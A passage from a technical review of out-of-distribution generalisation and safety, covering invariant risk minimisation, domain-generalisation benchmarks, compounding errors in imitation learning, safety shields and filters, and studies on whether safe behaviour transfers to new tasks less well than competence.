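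Rosenfeld and colleagues show that the problem can be worse when the mixture is non-linear. They construct a predictor that uses only the stable features near the training environments and all the features elsewhere. In training, it matches the ideal rule on all but a tiny share of cases, and its penalty is close to zero. In an environment far enough from the training ones, it behaves like a predictor produced by ordinary training on almost every case, and it is nearly always wrong if the unstable relations have reversed there. This could not happen if the training environments covered the whole range of possible ones, but ordinary training would then also do well.

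The proof shows that such a predictor exists and would score well, but not that IRM training finds it. Kamath and colleagues add that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, so the system can in effect recognise which one it is in. This would be harder if much the same scenes occurred at each site, only with different frequencies. Still, a low penalty in training is poor evidence that a rule is invariant.

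### What the practical penalty lets through

Kamath and colleagues found a different failure that remains even with unlimited data and any number of similar environments. They reduced Coloured MNIST to two yes-or-no cues, one for digit shape and one for colour. Shape is wrong in 10% of cases in every environment. Colour is wrong in 20% and 25% of cases in the two training environments and in 90% at test. The exact form of IRM uses shape alone and has a test loss of 0.18, compared with 0.28 for ordinary training. The version behind IRMv1, with its penalty enforced exactly, has a test loss of 0.38 and relies on colour more than ordinary training does.

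This happens because IRMv1 replaces w with a single number. The penalty then checks only whether scaling all the predictions up or down would help, and a predictor that uses colour can pass that check in every environment. Adding more environments where colour is wrong less than 28% of the time does not change the result. In experiments with neural networks, the effect was milder, and IRMv1 did about as well as ordinary training.

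The warehouse fits this two-cue model if somebody is in the way half the time at every site. With V's errors of 3% and 10%, the same equations give a predictor that estimates a 65% chance of a person when there is a body shape without a vest. At site C the true chance is about 99%. A predictor trained in the ordinary way on A and B would estimate 38%, so a robot that stopped only above 50% would drive on. The penalty would prevent this dangerous error, but a more cautious robot could still stop needlessly. The same predictor estimates a 35% chance that a vest on a rack is a person, when the true chance is about 1%, so a robot that stopped at 20% would stop for the rack.

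In real samples, chance differences between two sites mean that no useful predictor is exactly invariant, even when one is invariant in reality. When Kamath and colleagues changed their cues' error rates by half a percentage point or less, enforcing the penalty exactly produced a predictor that ignored every cue. So λ has to be large enough to discourage unstable cues but small enough to keep the good ones, and Kamath and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose it.

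### Tests on real data

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who also co-wrote the IRM paper, ran a comparison that made many researchers doubt methods of this kind. For *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), they built DomainBed, a set of image tasks in which a system learns from several environments and is tested on one it has never seen. In PACS, one of these tasks, it might learn from photographs, paintings and cartoons and then classify sketches. No method, including IRM, systematically beat ordinary training. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) describes the comparison as covering 14 algorithms on seven datasets, and attributes most of the gains in earlier papers to inconsistent testing.

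Newer results for IRM are similar. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) compared the two on three of these tasks, using a fixed image network so that only the training objective differed. Both averaged 62.2% accuracy on PACS and scored 37.6% on the sketches. IRM averaged 74.5% on VLCS, against 74.3%, and 56.1% on OfficeHome, against 56.5%. The paper's own causal method gained roughly two to four percentage points over recent baselines, so using causal structure may help more than IRM has.

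Image tests don't show whether the method failed to find the causal cues or the causal cues didn't help. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, avoided this ambiguity by choosing the cues themselves. For 16 prediction tasks about people, covering health, work, education, benefits and voting, they used published research to pick the features that almost certainly influence the outcome. For diabetes, for example, these included education and past smoking. They put high blood pressure in a separate group because diabetes can cause it.

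In all 16 tasks, models trained on every available feature were at least as accurate in the new environment as models trained only on causal features, within statistical error. The causal models also lost at least as much accuracy in the move, and in seven tasks they did little more than predict the most common answer. Five tasks included features caused by the outcome. In all five, adding these features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new environment, although such features are suspect in theory. Causal training methods did not help on any of the eight tasks where the researchers could test them, and invariant causal prediction identified a cause in only one of six tasks.

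Nastl and Hardt conclude that data of this kind rarely meet the theory's assumptions, and they do not think the result contradicts the theory. They compare it with a familiar finding in social science, that smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but much less so in California. A cause may work differently in another place because of conditions that nobody recorded.

### Whether those tests include the harmful kind of shift

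Relying on a cue like V is dangerous only at a site like C. If every test site resembled A or B, V would look like a good rule, and a method that rejected it would seem to discard useful information. Several replies to the negative results argue that the benchmarks lack sites like C.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined three of Nastl and Hardt's tasks with the largest gaps. Many of the features labelled causal, including place of birth and race in predictions of income, were among those whose relation to the outcome had changed most, while many non-causal features had hardly changed in their relation to it. They also simulated an outcome that could be predicted from one causal cue and several non-causal ones. The model that used every cue performed best when all relations stayed the same at test, but the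 model that used only the causal cue performed best when the relations of the non-causal cues reversed.

This explains the result, but knowing that truly causal features would be stable is of little practical use to a developer if the features that experts pick as causal, after consulting the research, turn out to be unstable. Machlanski and colleagues suggest that the experts may have chosen wrongly or that unrecorded variables may have interfered. Either could also happen in a hospital that wanted a safe model.

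The criticism of the image benchmarks is broader. Across many of them, models that are more accurate in training conditions are also more accurate in new ones, whereas one would expect the opposite if better models were exploiting misleading cues. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, attribute this to test data in which the misleading relations never change in a harmful way. In an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024), Salaudeen says that in a useful test the non-causal relations should reverse or become much weaker outside the training conditions, as they do by design in Coloured MNIST.

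Averages can also hide the harmful cases when the test set includes them. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, show that pooling different kinds of test examples can produce the same pattern, and use a search method to find coherent groups among them. Similarly, if one in a hundred scenes in a mixed warehouse test set came from site C and the rest from A, V would score about 96% and S 90%.

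The type of cue also matters. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) notes that Coloured MNIST has a simple misleading signal that changes strongly between environments, which suits methods like IRM. DomainBed-type shifts are subtle and involve many dimensions, which weakens the conditions under which a system can learn to remove them. Better benchmarks might therefore show the value of invariance more clearly without making it easier to achieve. These replies mostly show that the negative results came from mild shifts, not that an invariance method would have kept a real system safe under a severe one. There is still little evidence of such successes on natural data.

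The most useful positive result requires some labelled cases from the new setting. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give two reasons why invariant methods often lose to ordinary training: the data usually don't identify the invariant cues, and even when the data do identify them, those cues may predict poorly. They therefore use causal knowledge to draw up a short list of candidate rules. In their illustration, doctors predict skin cancer for patients with a different range of skin tones. One symptom certainly changes with skin tone, and a second might. One candidate rule uses only the causes of the disease, and the other adds the second symptom. The doctors can then choose between the rules using a few labelled cases from the new patients.

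For linear regression, they prove that this works once the best candidate's advantage in squared error exceeds roughly log(m)/n, where m is the number of candidates and n the number of labelled cases, provided the old data are plentiful and the inputs have not shifted too far. With a smaller advantage, no algorithm can reliably benefit from the list. The advantage grows with the change in how the cues arise, so causal knowledge helps most when that change is large. The warehouse would be similar. Among ten labelled scenes from site C, V would get about nine wrong and S about one, which would be enough to choose S. No number of unlabelled images could settle that choice. At a site like B, where both rules err in 10% of cases, labels would not separate them, but either choice would give the same error rate on average.

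### What an agent that copes with many shifts must have learned

Although causal features often fail to help, a system does need causal knowledge in one sense. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that any agent that keeps its regret low across a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of the process that generates its data. Regret is the gap between what an agent achieves and what the best possible policy would achieve. The lower the regret, the more accurate the model, and for an agent that is optimal under every shift the model is exact.

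The theorem has demanding premises:

- The shifts are interventions on the variables that affect the outcome, and the set includes mixtures of such interventions.
- The agent receives a description of each shift and chooses its policy accordingly.
- The best decision depends on the shift. If stopping were always best, an agent could do well without knowing anything.
- The agent's decision affects its reward but does not change the other variables that determine the reward.

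The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices. Suppose a robot approaches a blind corner, and the best policy is to stop whenever the chance of a person behind it exceeds 1%. An experimenter tells the robot that, with probability q, the aisle is closed and nobody can be there. For small q, the robot stops. If it starts to drive on when q reaches 98%, the experimenter can infer that the robot estimates a 50% chance of a person in an open aisle, since 2% of 50% is 1%. Repeating this with interventions on other variables reveals how they depend on each other.

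*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) describes later extensions, including one to sequential decisions, where an agent's actions can change its surroundings. The paper also drops the assumption that the agent is told which situation it is in. The agent then has to work this out from its own experience, and its memory must contain the information about the world.

The theorem is consistent with Nastl and Hardt's results, because it concerns agents that do well under a very wide range of shifts, while a model that needs to work in only a few similar places can rely on shortcuts. For safety, the theorem is most useful for identifying agents that will fail. If a robot cannot distinguish a change in dress code from a change in where people walk, it will do badly under some shift in that range. It is riskier to infer that an agent is safe because its causal model is accurate. Such an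 agent may still pursue a harmful goal, since low regret means doing well by whatever reward the theorem assumes. The theorem also does not imply that training on many environments will produce a robust agent.

### From the environments seen to one not seen

Users of all these methods observe that a relation is stable in some environments and assume that it will be stable in the next. Kamath and colleagues examine when this assumption is valid. They describe each environment by a set of numbers and ask whether a predictor that is invariant for some values of those numbers must be invariant for all of them. It need not be if the data merely change continuously with the numbers. In their example, a relation holds in infinitely many training environments that fill a quarter of the range but fails elsewhere. If the dependence is analytic, which means that its behaviour over any small stretch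 determines its behaviour everywhere, and there are finitely many possible inputs and outcomes, then invariance across almost any two distinct environments is enough to ensure invariance across all of them.

The physics of a braking robot might be roughly analytic in friction or speed, but differences between warehouses are unlikely to be analytic, because a manager can introduce a new uniform overnight. Suppose site D is a cold store where workers wear bulky insulated suits and often carry boxes that hide their outline. Rule S, which had an error of 10% at A, B and C, could miss most of the people at D. S was not strictly a causal rule, because a person in the way causes a body shape in the image, and clothing also affects that shape. Peters and colleagues avoid this difficulty by stating their assumption without the word "causality", but their guarantee covers only environments where that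 assumption holds.

One relation can also stay the same while another that safety depends on changes. If site D seals its floor with the slippery coating from the earlier example, body shape may still indicate people as reliably as before, but a robot that brakes at the old distance will hit them. Comparing sites A, B and C would not have revealed this problem if all three had ordinary concrete floors. Even after release, a monitor that checked only whether the robot recognised people would not detect it.

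A developer can use simple statistics to calculate how much testing more sites helps. If the developer picks two sites at random from all the warehouses where the robot might work, and the rule holds at both, then with 95% confidence it fails at fewer than 78% of the rest. Twenty successes lower that bound to 14%, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300, as it did with staged trials. These figures also assume that future warehouses will resemble today's, and that the developer did not just visit the sites that were easiest to reach.

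## When the system's own actions lead it into new states

A policy can leave its training conditions even when nothing outside it changes, such as the site or the uniforms, because each action helps determine the next state. If an image classifier mislabels one photograph, the mistake doesn't change the next photograph. But if a robot steers slightly too far left, it sees the next stretch of aisle from too far left. If it learned from a careful driver who kept to the middle, its training data contain few views from there.

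*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) gives an example from a driving game. A person drove a car round a track, and a program learned to predict the steering angle from the screen. This is imitation learning, which means learning a policy by copying an expert's recorded actions. The program predicted the person's steering almost as well on unseen recordings as on the training recordings, but when it drove, it failed three or four times a lap. Adding more recordings of the same kind never fixed the failures.

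### How an error rate of 0.1% can grow

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that an imitator's losses can grow with the square of the length of the task. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result as follows. A task has T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. In the states that the expert visits, the imitator chooses a different action from the expert with average probability ε. If J is the expected total cost, then

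J(imitator) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

The bound follows from what can happen after the first mistake:

1. Until its first mistake, the imitator acts exactly as the expert would, so it is still in states that the expert visits. The chance that its first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most ε_t, its error rate in the expert's states at that step. These rates average ε, so they add up to Tε.
2. After the first mistake, the imitator may be in states the expert never visited, where its error rate could be anything. At worst, it pays 1 more than the expert at every remaining step, or at most T in total.
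3. Multiplying the two gives an expected extra cost of at most Tε × T = T²ε.

Suppose ε is 0.001 and T is 100. A predictor that answers 100 separate questions makes Tε = 0.1 mistakes on average, but for a policy the bound is T²ε = 10. A policy can reach this bound if it errs 10% of the time at the first step, never errs again in the expert's states, and fails at all 100 steps whenever it gets the first one wrong. Its average error rate in the expert's states is still 0.1%, but its expected loss is 10% of 100 steps, or 10. When mistakes are spread evenly over the run, later ones have fewer steps left to affect, so the worst case is about 5.

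The chance of making any mistake during a run is at most Tε, or 10%, for both the policy and the predictor. Feedback therefore does not make a first mistake more likely, but it can make the effects of that mistake last. A robot may then spend the rest of the run in states where nobody has tested whether it stops for people. Longer tasks allow more chances for a first mistake and more time for its effects to continue. At 1,000 steps with the same ε, Tε is 1 and T²ε is 1,000, so the bound allows a mistake at every step.

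### Collecting corrections in the states the learner reaches

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which collects the expert's advice in the states that the learner itself reaches:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recording.
2. The learner performs the task, and the developer records the states it reaches.
3. The expert labels each of those states with the action they would have taken.
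4. The developer adds these labels to all the earlier data, retrains the learner and returns to step 2.

After enough rounds, at least one of the resulting policies has an expected extra cost of at most about uTε′, plus a constant. The term ε′ is the lowest average error that any single policy achieves across the states collected in all the rounds, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small. With u = 3 and ε′ = 0.001, the main term for a 100-step task is 0.3, compared with 10 for plain imitation. However, ε′ may be larger than the original ε, because the learner now has to do well in a wider range of states.

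In the driving game, Bagnell reports that DAgger soon had almost no failures per lap with the same number of examples from the teacher. But DAgger's guarantee is weakest for the worst accidents. If one wrong action sends a robot down a stairwell, no expert can recover, so u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than for plain imitation.

DAgger also requires an imperfect learner to act during training, which is hard to justify on a road or a ward. Ross and colleagues let the expert take control part of the time in early rounds, which reduces the risk. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, add that labelling is difficult for people, who must supply quick corrections without feeling their effect. They distinguish three cases according to whether these corrections are needed:

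- If the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly, enough ordinary demonstrations will do.
- If it cannot, but the expert sometimes visits every state that the learner will reach, a simulator can replace the live corrections. The extra cost then still grows only in proportion to T.
- If it cannot, and it reaches states that the expert never visits, live corrections are unavoidable in the worst case.

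The second case requires that no state be more than k times as common under the learner as under the expert, for some finite k, as in the multiplicative bounds on rare accidents. Spencer and colleagues suspect that many real tasks fall into this case. They also found that common research benchmarks fall into the first case, where plain imitation did very well, so success on those benchmarks is weak evidence of how a method will do on harder tasks.

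### When actions are continuous

The T² argument counts each action as right or wrong. This suits a choice between stopping and driving on, but a learner's steering angle almost never matches the expert's exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives an example in which a learner trained on n demonstrations comes within about 1/n of the expert's action but never matches it exactly. Every action then counts as wrong, so ε is 1 and the earlier bound guarantees nothing.

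With continuous actions, the outcome depends on whether small deviations shrink or grow. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that there are tasks in which the error in use is at least proportional to 1.05^H times the best achievable error on the expert's states, up to a ceiling. H is the number of steps, and over 100 steps this factor is about 130. The result holds even for systems that are stable, meaning that the effects of a disturbance die away exponentially, both under the expert's control and with no control at all. It has three main conditions:

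- The learner does not know how the system responds to actions, and it cannot practise or consult the expert after the demonstrations.
- The learned policy is smooth and depends only on the current state, and any randomness in it is the same in every state.
- The demonstrations are not spread widely enough to show what happens in every direction around the expert's path.

The proof uses two systems that look identical in the expert's data because the expert never strays in one direction. A small error then pushes the learner in that direction. In one version of the proof, each step multiplies this deviation by a + 1.5 in the first system and by a − 0.875 in the second, where a describes how the policy responds to the deviation. The two multipliers differ by more than 2, so no value of a can keep both between −1 and 1. The deviation therefore grows by at least about 19% per step in at least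 one of the systems. Doing nothing would keep both systems stable but would not imitate the expert.

This result concerns the hardest tasks of this kind and does not imply that every robot drifts exponentially. If the system is unstable without control, the worst case is more severe, and the factor can be 2^H, again up to a ceiling, for any method that learns from demonstrations alone. For discrete choices, such as the words a language model writes, Simchowitz and colleagues note that the growth is at most polynomial and that a suitable training objective can sometimes remove it.

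Two common practices in robotics avoid the exponential growth in errors, as Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) show in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. If the system is stable by itself, the policy can use action chunking, which means planning a sequence of actions and carrying them out without checking the state in between. The system's stability then damps the errors. If the system is not stable, developers can add random noise to the expert's actions during some demonstrations, so that the data include the expert's recoveries. Adding noise requires no repeated rounds of correction, but it assumes that the expert can recover from such disturbances.

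A robot that uses action chunking does not take in new observations during a sequence of actions, so it cannot stop for a person who steps out in the middle of one. To stop in time, it would need either sequences shorter than the time available for stopping or a separate sensor that could interrupt them.

### Learning from the brake light

Feedback can also turn a harmless cue into a dangerous one. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two models that learn to drive from recordings of a human driver. Model A sees the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the car brakes. Model B sees the same images with the dashboard hidden. Both fit the recordings well, but on the road only B brakes for pedestrians. A waits for the light to come on before it brakes, and because the light comes on only when the car brakes,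 A never starts braking.

This fault is hard to see in the recordings because the light almost always matches what the driver is doing. If the driver brakes for 20 frames, the light is off in the first and on in the other 19. A model that copies the light gets only the first frame wrong, but that is the frame in which the driver decided to brake.

De Haan and colleagues also cite an earlier driving experiment in a realistic video game. One policy received only the current view, while another also received the car's recent positions. The second predicted unseen recordings better, with a perplexity of 0.83 compared with 0.99 (lower is better). But it drove only about half as far and averaged 6.5 collisions compared with 3.4, although these counts varied widely. In De Haan and colleagues' own tests on simple control tasks and Atari games, giving a policy its previous action also made it perform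 worse or need many more demonstrations.

Their remedy is to find out by experiment which cues matter. With n cues there are 2^n subsets, so they train one network that can act on any subset and then try different subsets in the task. On two control tasks, tens of trial runs were enough to approach the performance of a policy that had never seen the misleading cue. For a car, however, some of those runs would use a policy that does not brake. They can instead ask an expert about the states where the network's actions differ most between subsets. On the control tasks this took far fewer questions than DAgger, but it did not work on the Atari games.

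Spencer and colleagues dispute that the problem is causal. In the tests they examined, the learner could observe every relevant variable, so enough varied data and a flexible enough model would recover the expert's policy. They see the failure as covariate shift caused by feedback. As with the vests at site C, the kind of shift depends on how the input is described. The brake light's relation to the right action changes in use, but the whole image's relation to it does not, because a pedestrian in the image still calls for braking.

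The choice of name affects which remedy looks promising, but neither account has produced a general remedy. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists recent cases in robotics, including policies that tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction. Each case has needed its own fix or resource-intensive live corrections, and nobody has shown that a fix for one case works for another. The paper also describes a shortcut that more data cannot remove, because copying an input is the exact solution to the imitation problem.

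### Invariance for policies

Three lines of work apply the idea behind invariant prediction and IRM to policies, and they differ in what they allow to change.

| Approach | What must stay fixed | What may vary |
|---|---|---|
| Block MDPs | How the underlying state responds to actions, and what earns reward | How each underlying state looks |
| Invariant policy learning | How hidden factors arise, and how the outcome depends on the action and on the observed and hidden factors | How the observed cues arise, including their link to the hidden factors |
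| Invariant policy optimization | Which action is best, given the learned features | Other properties of the task, such as the physical properties of a door |

An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of a task in which actions affect the next state. In a block MDP, the system receives rich observations, such as images, and each observation comes from exactly one simpler underlying state. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, learn a description of the state that carries over to new kinds of observations. They prove that, for certain classes of environments, this description contains with high probability exactly the features that causally affect the total reward. In the warehouse, this approach would suit a new camera or different lighting, but not the slippery floor coating, which changes how the robot responds to braking.

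*Invariant Policy Learning* (Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues, 2021) studies single decisions in which a hidden factor affects both an observed cue and the outcome. Its main example is like choosing between two doses of a drug when a hidden genetic factor determines which dose is better and a blood marker tracks that factor. Suppose the marker rises with the factor in one region but falls as the factor rises in another. A policy that learns to dose by the marker in the first region helps patients there but harms patients in the second. An invariant policy ignores the marker. The only other cue in the example predicts how well a patient will do but not which dose is better, so the invariant policy does no better than giving everyone the same dose.

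More generally, they prove that the best invariant policy does at least as well in every environment as any policy that always takes the same action. It also has the best worst-case performance of any policy, provided that some environments break the link between the unstable cues and the hidden factor. If no hidden factor affects both the cues and the outcome, pooling all the data is already optimal and invariance adds nothing. Testing for invariance is harder with policies. If the doctors who produced the records used the marker to choose doses, outcomes can differ between regions because of those choices, so the test has to reweight the records to imitate a policy that ignores the marker.

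This theory leaves out both difficulties that arise when a policy's own actions cause the shift. It treats each decision separately, so an action never changes the next state. It also assumes that every combination of observed cues can occur in every environment, so the policy never faces a combination that could not have occurred in training.

*Invariant Policy Optimization* (Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar, 2021) studies tasks with many steps. The method looks for features on which one rule for choosing actions is optimal in all the training environments, which is IRM's constraint with actions in place of labels. It carried over to new conditions better than standard training in linear control problems, grid worlds and a task in which a robot opens doors. Because the constraint is so similar, the method may share IRM's weakness that a rule can look invariant in a few training environments and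 fail in a new one.

### A longer task with nothing else changed

A policy can become unsafe even when everything these methods hold fixed stays the same. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, tested this on a simulated cart-pole, a cart that moves left and right to balance an upright pole. A neural network trained on 200-step runs learned to move the cart to the right while keeping the pole within 0.15 radians (about 9 degrees) of vertical. It was perfectly safe in tests of that length. When Bastani extended the tests to 1,000 steps, its probability of safety was essentially zero, although the cart, pole and safety limit had not changed.

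The network learned by trial in a simulator and had no expert to copy, so the problem is not confined to imitation. It probably arises here because training on 200 steps does not penalise a slow drift that becomes dangerous only later. Bastani defines the probability of safety as the share of visited states that are safe, but that share should be at least 20% if the first 200 of 1,000 steps were still safe. The reported figure may therefore be the share of whole runs that were safe.

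The network still moved the cart well in the long runs, so a developer who looked only at its task score would have missed the failure. Bastani's remedy, a shield, remained 100% safe at both run lengths. Before each action, it simulates the next state and checks whether a backup policy could still steady the pole from there. If not, the backup policy takes over. The safety guarantee requires an exact model of how the cart responds to each action, which a robot on an unfamiliar floor would not have.

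## Whether safety carries over less well than competence

In longer runs, Bastani's cart-pole network was still skilled but no longer safe. Some researchers argue that skill generally carries over to new situations more readily than safety, while others argue the opposite.

### Copying a safe teacher and an unsafe one

The most direct comparison comes from Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* They study systems that learn which task to do only once they are in use, such as a drone sent to a new destination. They divide safety into two parts:

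- Risk avoidance means staying out of a known set of banned states, such as restricted airspace.
- Risk handling means limiting the damage when something goes wrong anyway, such as a sudden gust.

Each student learns some tasks by copying either a teacher that works safely or one that ignores safety, and the researchers then test it on other tasks. They score each student by how closely it matches its teacher instead of comparing rewards, because a safety requirement changes how much reward is attainable.

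They argue that safe behaviour can depend on the task in a more complicated way than unsafe behaviour does. Suppose a drone's destination moves one metre to the right. The direct route hardly changes, but if a banned area lies in the way, the shortest safe route may switch from one side of it to the other. A student that had practised on only a few destinations would have to guess where the switch occurs.

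### How sharply the right controller changes

Slutzky and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple system:

x_{t+1} = A·x_t + B·u_t + D·w_t.

Here x is the deviation from the desired state, u is the correction and w is a disturbance. In one dimension, each step incurs a penalty of Qx² + Ru², where Q is the weight on deviations and R is the weight on corrections. Each task has a different Q. A controller is a number K, and the correction is u = Kx. The unsafe controller minimises the expected penalty under random disturbances. The safe one minimises the penalty under the worst disturbances of a limited total size, a requirement called H∞-robustness. The theory therefore covers risk handling but not risk avoidance.

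For each kind of controller, the best K is a function of Q. The Lipschitz constant of that function, written Lip, is the largest change in K per unit change in Q, over all pairs of tasks. If it is large, two similar tasks may need very different controllers, so examples from one say less about the other. Theorem 1 states that

Lip(K_safe) ≥ α³ / [‖A‖ · (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)] × Lip(K_unsafe).

In several dimensions, A, B, D, Q and R are matrices, and ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which the uncorrected system can multiply a deviation in one step. The number α lies between 0 and 1. It is 1 if the direction in which deviations persist most is also the one in which corrections are strongest and cheapest. The theorem has three assumptions:

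- Deviations die away quickly without any correction. For B = R = 1, ‖A‖ must be below about 0.26.
- A, B and D are symmetric, and they and R all commute, so the system splits into independent one-dimensional parts.
- In at least one of the directions that determine α, neither A nor D is zero.

With α = 1 and B = R = 1, the coefficient is 1/(6‖A‖). At ‖A‖ = 0.05 it is 3.3, so the safe controller is at least 3.3 times as sensitive to the task. At ‖A‖ = 0.2 it is 0.83, which is below 1, so the theorem no longer shows any gap. A value of 0.05 also means that 95% of a deviation disappears by itself in one step. A robot pushed off its path stays off until it steers back, so its A is close to 1, well outside the theorem's range.

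The gap can be much larger than the theorem guarantees. In the one-dimensional case, which has an exact solution, the steepest slope is A/(1 − A²) for the unsafe controller and 1/(1 − A) for the safe one. The ratio of the safe slope to the unsafe slope is therefore (1 + A)/A, which is 21 at A = 0.05, 6 at A = 0.2 and about 2 when A is close to 1. Slutzky and colleagues also estimated this ratio for random systems with four and eight dimensions, many of which broke the assumptions, and it was consistently above 1.

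However, the steepest slope can be a misleading measure of difficulty. At A = 0.2, the exact safe controller changes quickly as Q rises from 0 to 0.16, then stays the same until Q reaches 1. The unsafe controller keeps changing over the whole range. So in one dimension, the safe controller is harder to learn for the least demanding tasks but easier for all the others. Slutzky and colleagues list using the Lipschitz constant as a stand-in for generalisation among the theory's limitations.

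### What the students got wrong

Their experiments measure the difficulty of new tasks directly. The first used linear control in ten dimensions. One pair of students learned from the exact controllers for the training tasks, and another pair learned from sampled actions. In the second, a simulated quadcopter flew to 30 training destinations and 10 new ones. For risk avoidance it had to stay out of 25 forbidden cubes, and for risk handling it had to withstand a force of up to 20% of its weight. In the third, LLaMA-3.2, a language model with one billion parameters, learned to enter customer records through a web browser by copying the much larger GPT-5.2. It trained on 24 kinds of task and was tested on six others. The safe teacher followed seven rules, such as warning the user before it saved personal data or entered a phone number that did not have ten digits.

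| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear control, exact controllers | Safe | 0 by definition | 1,265.5 |
| Linear control, exact controllers | Unsafe | 0 by definition | 14.2 |
| Linear control, sampled actions | Safe | 2.2 | 4,018.1 |
| Linear control, sampled actions | Unsafe | 1.4 | 33.8 |
| Quadcopter | Safe (risk avoidance) | 0.6 | 144.7 |
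| Quadcopter | Safe (risk handling) | 0.7 | 194.2 |
| Quadcopter | Unsafe | 0.3 | 24.8 |
| Customer records | Safe | 16.5% | 25.9% |
| Customer records | Unsafe | 15.8% | 16.9% |

For linear control and the quadcopter, the error is the squared difference from the teacher's output, divided by the squared size of that output and multiplied by 10,000. An error of 4,018 means the squared difference is about 40% of the squared size of the teacher's output. For customer records, the error is the share of actions that do not exactly match the teacher's.

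In every setting, the two students did about equally well on familiar tasks, but the student of the safe teacher did clearly worse on new ones. The gap on new tasks was more than a hundredfold in linear control with sampled actions, six- to eightfold for the quadcopter, and about one and a half times for the language model.

But none of these figures measures safety violations. A quadcopter's percentage difference from its teacher does not show whether it hit a cube, because a tiny deviation could cause a collision and a quadcopter that differed by a few per cent could still avoid them all. In the customer-records test, a correct warning counts as an error if its wording differs from the teacher's, and only the safe teacher had to give such warnings. The students also had less information than their teachers, which may explain some of the extra error. The quadcopter's input contained its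 own state and destination but not the positions of the cubes, and the language model was not given the rules in its teacher's instructions.

Slutzky and colleagues add that they studied only imitation, so systems that learn by trial and error might behave differently. They conclude that more training on a subset of tasks may not be enough, and suggest looking for task representations that simplify the link between a task and its safe execution.

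### A policy that only has to stay upright

An older experiment found the opposite. In *Protective Policy Transfer*, Yu, Liu and Turk (2020) trained two policies for each of several simulated legged robots. The task policy earned reward mainly for moving forward, and the protective policy mainly for staying in safe states, which for these robots meant not falling over. They started the protective policy's training from states that the task policy had reached with noise added to its actions, so the protective policy practised recovering from the situations where it would be needed.

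They then moved three of the robots to a different physics simulator, added a delay of 8 to 50 milliseconds, and varied properties such as body weight. They ran each policy 200 times for up to 1,000 steps, ending a run when the robot became unsafe.

| Robot | Run completed, task policy | Run completed, protective policy | Reward kept, task policy | Reward kept, protective policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
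| Hopper | 15% | 75% | 29% | 99% |
| HalfCheetah | 30% | 100% | 14% | 94% |
| Walker2D | 17% | 97% | 39% | 95% |

"Reward kept" compares each policy's reward in the new simulator with its own reward in the old one. The protective policy did better on both measures for all three robots. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the stable poses it learned, such as standing upright, which are less sensitive to a change in physics than running. They used the protective policy as a fallback for the task policy, and the combination scored about 1,700 on the Hopper, compared with 402 for a policy trained only on randomised physics.

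Yu and colleagues warn that a protective policy may not transfer better in other problems. It did so here partly because its job was easier, since a robot can avoid falling by standing still but has to move to get anywhere.

### Whether the danger depends on the task

Yu and colleagues changed the physics and kept the task the same, while Slutzky and colleagues did the reverse. Yu's protective policy also did not depend on the task, because the robot should stay upright whether it is fetching a parcel or delivering one. Slutzky's safe teachers had to combine safety with a different task each time.

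*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows how completely safety and competence can be separated. A safety filter, like Bastani's shield, replaces any unsafe action that a policy proposes. Oh and colleagues start from a set of failure states, such as collisions, and find the largest set of states from which some policy can avoid failure for ever. An action is safe if it is certain to keep the system inside that largest set. A perfect filter lets every safe action through and replaces every unsafe action with a safe one.

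None of these definitions includes the reward, so the same filter works for every task with the same failure states and physics. The paper proves that a system learning behind a perfect filter never fails, even during training, and that the best policy it can learn does as well as the best safe policy. The proof assumes that a perfect filter exists, that the system starts inside the safe set and that the physics never changes. A slippery floor coating would shrink the safe set and make the old filter wrong.

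By this standard, the danger in the quadcopter's risk-avoidance test did not depend on the task either. The cubes stayed in the same places for every destination, so one perfect filter would have protected every flight. The student had no filter and instead learned a single rule for choosing actions based on the destination. The cubes affected that rule only through the routes its teacher flew. The rules for customer records were also the same in every task, and the benchmark can use ordinary code to check compliance. In both cases, the best safe behaviour depends on the task, but a check on the next action need not, so a developer can avoid part of the problem by building the check separately.

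In the linear system, no single safety check covers every task, because safety there means limiting the worst-case cost, and the task defines the cost.

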